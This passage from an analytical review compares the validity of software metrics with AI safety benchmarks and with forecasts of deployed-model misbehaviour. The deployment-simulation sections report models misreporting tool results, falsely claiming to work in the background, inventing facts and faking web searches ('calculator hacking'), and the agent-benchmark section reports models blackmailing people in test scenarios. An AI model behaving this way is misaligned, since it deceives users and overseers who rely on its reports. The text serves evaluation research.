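Desai and colleagues also tested whether shared format predicts the correlation between two benchmarks better than shared concept does. They classified each of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks as multiple choice, free text with an exact match, or free text scored by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero.

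The second result is less convincing than it looks because format and concept overlap heavily in this set. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. The tenth refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judge-scored refusal tests. This is consistent with format mattering, but it is only one benchmark. A better test would put the same harmful requests into several formats.

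Several of the bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a clearer comparison. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, they agreed less, by an average of 0.72. For example, BBQ's gender score ranked models much more similarly to BBQ's race score than to DecodingTrust's gender score.

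BBQ is especially important because some developers report it as their only measure of bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and BBQ accuracy counts both as the same error. BBQ accuracy's average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier factor analysis by other researchers had also linked BBQ to reasoning.

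This finding applies to BBQ's accuracy score. BBQ also has a bias score, which developers report less often. A developer who improved a model's reasoning could raise its BBQ accuracy without reducing the share of its errors that reflect stereotypes.

The researchers made a similar argument about DecodingTrust's fairness test, which asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and checks for differences between groups. Scores on this test correlated more closely with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, perhaps because models that know more about real inequality produce larger differences. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlations and then tested it on the same data.

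### Whether one ability explains a score

Correlations between whole benchmarks cannot show whether the items within one benchmark belong together. Stewart and colleagues examined this for HarmBench with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and estimates the probability of a pass as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

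A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance of passing one with a difficulty of 2. On HarmBench, passing means refusing, so a difficult item is one that models tend to comply with. More flexible versions let some items separate models more sharply than others, or give even the weakest model some chance of passing.

Difficulty alone can therefore explain why a model passes some items and fails others. But when one model does well on copyright requests and badly on hacking requests while another does the reverse, the explanation has to include more than one ability for each model.

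Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers in the HELM Safety data, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden answers. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a statistical model gives a higher probability to the actual outcome. The first row below is a baseline that uses only HarmBench's overall pass rate of 67%. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical probability.

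| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same pass rate for every answer | 0.63 | 53% |
| One ability, items differ in sharpness | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct requests, longer scenarios, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |

The fair comparison is between 0.322 for the single-ability model and 0.258 for the three-ability model. The 0.470 result understates how well a single-ability model can do, since even the simplest version, which assumes that all items separate ability levels equally well, reached 0.330. The three-ability model still did better on all five random splits of the data.

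Much of the difference comes from copyright. The abilities for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated at 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with scenarios. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two, which means the models typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 75% and 76%. The second ability still improved predictions every time, but only slightly. A single HarmBench score without copyright items might therefore be enough to roughly compare how readily models refuse.

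Combining the items can also create misleading differences between developers. Two models with equal ability should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever made them. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single overall ability, 13 items were still easier for one developer's models. When they matched models separately on the three abilities, only one item was. Models with the same overall score may have had different mixes of strengths. But the scores for the three abilities come from the same items being tested, so matching on them could also hide real differences between the developers.

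Desai and colleagues used item response theory to test, for pairs of benchmarks, whether giving each AI model a separate ability for each benchmark predicted its answers better than giving it one shared ability. They measured this by the chance that the statistical model ranks a passed item above a failed one. Separate abilities raised that chance by about 1 percentage point for capability benchmarks in the same group and by about 3 points for safety benchmarks. This agrees with the correlations, but the gains are small. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, and they noted that many safety benchmarks may not.

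### Composite scores

A composite score combines several metrics into one number. In software, the best-known example is the Maintainability Index. A common version is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L

where V is the average Halstead volume of a program's modules, C their average cyclomatic complexity and L their average number of lines. Doubling the average length lowers the index by about 11 points, even before the increase in volume. An increase of 49 in average complexity has the same effect. A program of short but tangled modules can therefore score as well as one of long, simple modules, although maintainers would face quite different problems.

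Arif and colleagues argue that no single number can capture something as varied as maintainability. They cite earlier research suggesting that the choice of metrics can affect the result more than the code's maintainability does. Researchers still use the maintainability index to judge code written by AI. Averages within a composite can also hide extreme cases. A class with nine methods of complexity 2 and one of complexity 30 has an average complexity of 4.8, well below McCabe's limit of 10.

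HELM Safety averages five benchmarks: HarmBench, the three saturated refusal datasets, and BBQ. Two hypothetical models show what this average can hide.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| BBQ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Each of the three saturated datasets | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mean of all five | 0.868 | 0.868 |

Model A complies with many harmful requests, and model B makes many mistakes on questions about social groups. A company choosing a public chatbot might reject A, and one that wants to screen job applications might reject B. The mean gives neither company a reason to prefer either model. The three saturated datasets make up 60% of the mean but contribute little to the differences between models. Those differences depend mainly on HarmBench, which mixes refusal with memorisation, and BBQ, whose accuracy score is closely related to reasoning.

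One reply is that the parts of a composite metric need not correlate. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total can be useful even if these signs don't correlate, and removing one for that reason would make the score worse. Desai and colleagues use this example to show the limits of their own method. A low correlation is evidence against a metric only if a single attribute is supposed to produce all the scores.

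The same could be true of safety. A model might refuse to help with weapons, flatter its users and leak personal information, and there is no reason to expect these behaviours to be correlated. Even within bias, a model could treat men and women equally when assessing loan applications but use stereotypes when writing stories. Desai and colleagues therefore do not conclude that benchmarks with low correlations are badly made.

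This is a good defence of a composite that its makers present as a summary of separate risks. But they must then justify their choice of parts and weights, because the scores themselves no longer support combining them. A plain average of five benchmarks gives a ten-point drop on HarmBench the same weight as a ten-point drop on BBQ. People who use an Apgar score can also see its five ratings, but a buyer who sees only a safety average cannot tell model A from model B.

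The defence is weaker for a benchmark named after one attribute. If bias has many sides, a developer who reports one benchmark has measured only one of them, and should name that side rather than report a result for "bias". The many sides of bias could explain why BBQ's results differ from those of other bias benchmarks, but not why its accuracy score ranks models in much the same way as a reasoning test.

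## Whether a metric adds anything beyond program size or model capability

ICH, the cohesion measure that rose with the number of faults, may have measured class size, and BBQ's accuracy score ranks models in much the same order as a reasoning test does. Both metrics' results may come from a confounder, a third quantity that produces a correlation between a metric and a criterion. The main candidates are program size for code and general capability for AI models.

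Program size can confound almost every code metric, because most of them count something. A class of 1,000 lines usually has more methods, branches and calls to other classes than a class of 100 lines, and more chances for programmers to make mistakes. Even the number of commas in a class would probably correlate with its number of faults, because both tend to increase with size.

### Partial correlation

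Partial correlation estimates how closely a metric and defects are related once the part of each that size can predict is removed. If M is the metric, D the number of defects and S size, the formula is

r(MD, given S) = (r_MD − r_MS × r_SD) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_SD²))

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.6 with defects and at 0.8 with program size, and size correlates at 0.7 with defects. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the metric and defects, leaving only 0.04 unexplained. Dividing that 0.04 by √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.43 gives a partial correlation, controlling for size, of about 0.09.

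A second metric might also correlate at 0.6 with defects but at only 0.3 with size. Its partial correlation with defects, controlling for size, would be 0.57. The two metrics would look equally good in a study that ignored size, although the first adds almost nothing to a line count.

The result is sensitive to small errors when the metric and size are closely related. If the first metric's correlation with size were 0.7 instead of 0.8, its partial correlation would be 0.22. With 100 modules, the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.11 to 0.28, which would not rule out a modest effect.

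### The class-size study

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, argued that size might explain many of the published validation results. They illustrated the problem with invented data on 220 classes:

| | Large, faulty | Large, not faulty | Small, faulty | Small, not faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coupling | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
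| Low coupling | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

About 91% of the large classes and 9% of the small ones are faulty, whether their coupling is high or low. Coupling therefore makes no difference among classes of similar size. Across all sizes, however, 83% of the highly coupled classes are faulty and only 17% of the others, because nearly all the highly coupled classes are large. The odds of a fault (faulty classes divided by fault-free ones) are 22.9 times as high for highly coupled classes as for the others in the combined data, but equal within each size group.

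They then studied 174 classes from a telecommunications framework written in C++. Developers had traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. These faults were a better criterion than the faults found in testing, which many studies use. Of the seven metrics that varied enough to analyse, five were associated with faults when tested alone. The last two columns below show the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means no association.

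| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, ignoring size | Odds multiplier, controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

None of the five metrics was significantly associated with faults after the researchers controlled for size. Size remained significant in every model, with multipliers from 1.86 to 2.80. A journal version of the study appeared in 2001.

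The first three metrics correlate so strongly with lines of code that their effects are hard to separate from those of size in a sample of 174 classes. The result for coupling is more informative because coupling was only moderately related to size, yet its association still disappeared. Lack of cohesion may have a small effect of its own that the study was too small to detect.

Most earlier validation studies, including the Maryland experiment, had tested metrics one at a time without controlling for size. Some studies that did control for size still found an association between coupling and faults. El Emam's 2001 review compares seven coupling metrics across one C++ system and two Java systems, and each metric was associated with faults in at least one of them. Coupling between objects was associated with faults in the C++ system, the only one where researchers tested it. None of the four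 metrics tested in all three systems was associated with faults in every system. Lack of cohesion had no effect in any of the three studies that tested it with size controlled, including the study of 174 classes.

### Whether researchers should control for size

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come causally before the metric it distorts. Developers can measure many object-oriented metrics at least as early as size, so in Evanco's view size is not a confounder. Evanco also argued that adding size to a defect model can make the model internally inconsistent.

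The causal order matters because size could be a step between the metric and the faults, which statisticians call a mediator. For example, tight coupling might force programmers to write extra code to convert data between classes, and they might make mistakes in that code. Coupling would then cause faults by making classes longer. A study that compared only classes of equal length would miss this effect and might wrongly conclude that coupling is harmless. The three correlations in the formula would be the same if size were a confounder, so researchers cannot use the partial correlation to tell whether size is a mediator or a confounder.

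Evanco's point about timing is less convincing. What a class has to do may determine both its coupling and its eventual length before anyone can count its lines. Developers can also calculate some size measures during high-level design, including two of the three used in *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size* (Zhou, Leung and Xu, 2009). In that study's data from Eclipse, a programming tool, ignoring size generally exaggerated the association between object-oriented metrics and how prone a class was to change, whichever of the three measures was used. For many metrics, controlling for size removed the association or reversed its direction. These results concern changes rather than faults, and a size measure taken at design time could still be a mediator.

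Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, tested six metrics on 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes. They asked whether size accounted for part of each metric's relationship with defects, and whether that relationship was stronger or weaker in large classes. Size consistently accounted for part of the relationship only for coupling between objects. For the other metrics, the result varied by system. They also summarise a 2017 study by Gil and Lalouche, which found that metrics may lose their predictive power once size is controlled. Tahir and colleagues advise testing for the effect of size in each dataset, because neither always controlling for size nor never controlling for it suits all 23 systems.

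How much this dispute matters depends on what the metric is for. If a company wants a rule such as "keep coupling low", it needs to know whether coupling causes faults, and a model that controls for a mediator can give the wrong answer. The causal order is less important if a team only wants to choose classes to inspect, because the team just needs to know whether the metric finds faulty classes that a line count would miss. Tahir and colleagues report correlations with defects for five large open-source systems, and none of the other metrics beat lines of code by more than 0.04 in any of them. A combination of metrics might do better than any single metric, but a team that can use only one would lose very little by counting lines.

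### Test coverage

Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is also confounded by size, because a suite with more tests usually covers more code and finds more faults. Many teams still treat high coverage as a sign that their tests are good at finding faults.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, inserted small artificial faults into the programs, and counted how many each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which also consider the outcomes of decisions, were no more informative.

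The mediator argument applies here too, because developers usually raise coverage by writing more tests. Comparing suites of equal size therefore leaves out much of the benefit of trying to raise coverage. The study still gives a good reason not to assume that, when two suites are the same size, the one with higher coverage will find many more faults.

### Capability as a confounder in AI safety

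A more capable language model knows more facts, follows instructions better and makes fewer reasoning errors. This can raise its score on a safety benchmark even if nobody has done anything to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this effect. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that none would dominate because of its units. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would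 score 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second would score 0.

In the actual data, this single component accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. A model's capability score is its value on this component. In the published examples, scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues then adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score.

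| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as scored by a language model | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups, where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
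| BBQ, ambiguous | The same kind of question, where the text does not give the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore at least as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks typically are to each other. A developer could improve its scores on both just by training a larger model.

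Ren and colleagues count negative correlations as low. This suits their purpose, because a developer cannot use a larger model to look better on a test where larger models do worse. But a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as the average one between capability benchmarks, only in the opposite direction. Anyone comparing the sycophancy of two models of very different capability should therefore allow for the difference in capability, as they would with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

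Two metrics of the same attribute can also differ in how strongly they depend on model capability. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B, where lower is better. B scores worse only because it is less accurate. Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error. The Brier score is reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

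### Newer evidence on safety and capability

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger and newer set of benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. This is partly because the correlations within some of these groups were very weak.

Their comparison of separate and shared abilities supports the same conclusion. Assuming separate abilities rather than a shared one improved predictions by only 1.2 percentage points for an ethics and a capability benchmark, the same gain as for two capability benchmarks. The gain was 1.6 points for unsafe behaviour and capability, and 6.2 points for refusal and over-refusal. Statistically, an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark looked about as similar as two capability benchmarks did.

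The direction of the relationship differs between the groups. Ethics scores apparently rise with capability, as they did for Ren and colleagues. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores correlate negatively and strongly with capability, and the researchers had to reverse them before fitting a shared ability. If higher is better for those scores, as in the paper's main chart, more capable models behaved worse. Bias results are mixed, since DecodingTrust's fairness test correlated negatively with knowledge. A developer who scaled up a model could therefore expect better results on ethics and possibly worse ones on privacy, so it would be a poor summary to say that safety benchmarks measure capability.

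Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability in their correlations, though they suggest doing so in future work. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) controlled for it in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using a smaller set of benchmarks that test models as agents. They measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on each measure, removed from the benchmark rankings what the capability ranking could predict, and correlated the remainders.

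The clearest result concerns AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out multi-step harmful tasks. After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance in these models (0.08), so it is unlikely to explain this result. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of such compliance, not of safety in general. The estimate is also based on 19 models from eight developers, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

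Other results were less conclusive. None of the safety scores detectably correlated with success on ordinary customer-service tasks after controlling for capability, but the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. More capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. In an enlarged set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, and the difference could be due to chance.

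Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had developed them. This suggests that safety scores can reflect something other than capability, perhaps the companies' different training methods, although the study cannot identify the cause.

### Where size and capability differ

Researchers can measure program size directly by counting lines, and different counting rules usually rank programs in much the same order. They have to infer model capability from other benchmarks, which have validity problems of their own. The choice of benchmark also affects how closely a safety metric appears to track capability. On R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, Wang and colleagues found that one measure of accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU but at 0.49 with GPQA.

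Controlling for a confounder removes only part of its effect if the confounder is measured imperfectly. Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with a safety score and at 0.7 with a criterion, and fully explains the correlation of 0.56 between them. With a perfect measure of capability, the partial correlation between the score and the criterion would be zero. With a measure whose reliability is 0.7, it would be 0.28, and the safety score would wrongly appear to add information beyond capability. The knowledge tests that Wang and colleagues used leave out skills such as planning and using tools, so their adjusted figures could have this problem.

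Studies of AI models also have much smaller samples, usually a few dozen models, many from the same families, while Tahir and colleagues had more than 11,000 classes. On their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

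The most important difference is that some kinds of safety require capability. A model cannot refuse to help with a nerve agent if it doesn't recognise the recipe, or ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page if it can't distinguish them from the user's. If better understanding makes a model refuse more reliably, capability is a mediator, and controlling for it would hide a real improvement in safety. The same argument applies to coupling and size.

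Causing harm can also require capability. A model is scored as safe on AgentHarm whenever it fails to complete a harmful task, whether it refused or was incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect lack of skill, and a more capable model equally willing to attempt harmful tasks could score worse.

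So a high correlation with capability is not enough to reject a safety metric. A company choosing between two finished models may reasonably prefer the one that resists hidden instructions better, even if it resists them only because it is more capable. But if a developer claims that a new training method made its model safer, the developer should show that the model improved more than its capability would predict. Ren and colleagues have this second use in mind when they recommend reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

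### Improvement over a cheap baseline

El Emam's requirement that a new metric improve on existing ones provides a practical test without settling the causal questions. For code, the existing metric that is easiest to measure is lines of code. An evaluator can predict defects from size alone, then add the new metric and check how much the predictions improve, preferably on modules not used to build the model.

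In the first example above, size explains 49% of the variation in defects (0.7²), and adding the metric raises this to 49.4%. Adding the second metric instead, which has the same correlation of 0.6 with defects, raises it to about 66%. Only the second would justify much effort to collect. If a metric's advantage is that it is available earlier, for instance from a design, the fair comparison is with a measure of size available at the same stage.

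For a safety metric, one baseline is a capability score or the amount of computation used to train the model. Another is a trivial strategy that requires no understanding. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

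Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below the trivial program, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model that was best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, scored only 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the trivial program 0.5 and would have shown that it does no better than chance. Publishing the trivial program's score next to the models' scores takes almost no effort. A metric meant to forecast behaviour after release also needs a baseline, such as how often the previous model misbehaved.

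## Whether AI safety metrics predict behaviour after release

A software team can check a defect forecast by releasing the program and counting the defects. The nearest AI counterpart is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often the model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured the rates in real ChatGPT conversations. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models in the GPT-5 series, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

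### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
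4. The researchers fix the list of categories and a scoring prompt for each. A judge model scores the replies, and the share that falls into a category is the forecast for it.
5. After release, the same judge scores replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, GPT-5.4 falsely told the user that it was working on something in the background in 12.1 of every 100,000 simulated replies. After release, the rate was 8.3. The rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, had been 16.

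The prompts are a random sample of real use, unlike a benchmark's, and models classify the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they do real ones. The main simplification is that the new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation misses anything that develops over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

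Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty, for instance whether it invents facts or misreports what a tool returned.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two that take less work to produce. The first is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous model did. The second uses Challenging Prompts, an older test set from OpenAI's system cards, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers only nine of the forbidden-content categories. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the researchers converted the failure rates to production rates by fitting a line for each category to data from three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, which makes the second forecast easier to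 beat.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. In the study, both simulation and the older test set could be used to predict this in 27 cases, covering nine categories of misbehaviour for each of three new models.

| Change in the production rate | Simulation right | Older test set right |
|---|---|---|
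| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Simulation's 12 correct predictions out of 13 are a good result, but only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. Three of the older test set's six misses concern extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test could only predict no change. They still count as misses, because a test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes. Without those three cases, simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the older test set in 7.

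A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, only which ones the simulation forecasts will change that much. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation made 12 such forecasts, and 10 had the right direction. That is still a good result, and it is a fairer guide to how far a developer could trust a forecast of a large change.

### Forecasting the rate itself

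Forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would be a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and anyone who knows roughly which ones are common can predict the rates well enough to get one. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but mentioned being in an evaluation in only about 2. Across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for predictions from simulation and about 0.87 for predictions that repeat the previous model's rates.

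Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses publicly before release, including that simulation would beat the previous model's rates. To test this, they scored each forecast *f* against the number *K* of bad replies among *N* real ones:

score = −[K ln f + (N − K) ln(1 − f)] / N

A lower score is better. The formula heavily penalises forecasts that are far too low, and it penalises the same proportional error more for common behaviours than for rare ones.

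The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two errors in the comparison forecasts. Both errors had favoured simulation.

| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat the previous rate | p | Categories where it beat the older test set | p |
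|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Simulation never significantly beat the previous model's rates, and on the corrected figures its average score was slightly worse. The revised forecasts did beat the older test set, but the forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either comparison. Williams and colleagues write that the final result against the older test set should not count as confirmatory, despite its p-value of 0.047.

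A few common behaviours largely determined the overall result. Simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would invent facts 127 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 322, so the previous model's rate of 268 was a better predictor. Simulation did much better on misreported tool results, forecasting 198 against an actual 207, while the previous model's rate was only 65. Its advantage over the previous model's rate in this category almost cancelled out its disadvantage on invented facts.

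Simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This split favours simulation, because using the previous rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do worse the more rates change. But a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse forecasts for stable behaviours in return for some warning of large changes.

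### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation-based forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own release. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in production, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself, as most of the largest errors did. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since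 fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, though new forecasts are needed to confirm this.

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This supports the registered hypothesis that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects any such misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations.

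### The same judge on both sides

The same judge model scored both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it misses half of all cases of a behaviour, and the true rate is 20 per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release, it will report 10 per 100,000 both times and the forecast will look perfect. A software team would have the same problem if it forecast how many warnings a static analysis tool would give for the next release, then checked the forecast with the same tool. Agreement would show that the team can predict the tool's output, but not that the warnings correspond to defects.

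Williams and colleagues used judges that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, and they acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect. For several categories, the judge uses the model's written reasoning to infer its intent. A later model whose written reasoning reveals less could therefore appear to misbehave less, both in the simulation and in production. Human labels for a random sample of real conversations would be a more independent criterion, although people also disagree about some of these categories.

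The outcomes also cover only part of what OpenAI's models do, because the main study excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, users who do not share their data, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Within the traffic it covers, the production rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. A forecast could therefore look good or bad depending on which two weeks the researchers chose to check. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

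Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't safely repeat old tasks on live systems, and the files it would need may have changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it a copy of the code as it had been at the time, the original session, records of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A judge then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, shown in pairs. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% with all of it, about what guessing would give. The researchers had tuned the imitator against this kind of judge, so another judge might do better. A more direct test compared misbehaviour rates, which were close in simulated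 and real GPT-5.4 sessions. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no outcomes to compare them with.

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The card reports a median simulation error of 1.2 times, but this comes from simulating GPT-5.5 with conversations from GPT-5.5's own release, so it measures how realistic the simulation is and leaves out any error from changes in what users ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Improving a metric can therefore prevent its developers from validating it, unless they keep the old version running until the outcomes are known.

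### Public conversations and the agreement with Petri

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour in 19 categories with the rates in production.

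For dishonesty and similar misbehaviour, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the judge could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not. Outsiders usually cannot read this reasoning, so the small average difference is encouraging, but forecasts of how often a model conceals uncertainty were much worse without it. In the main study, which covered fewer models, the average factor was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

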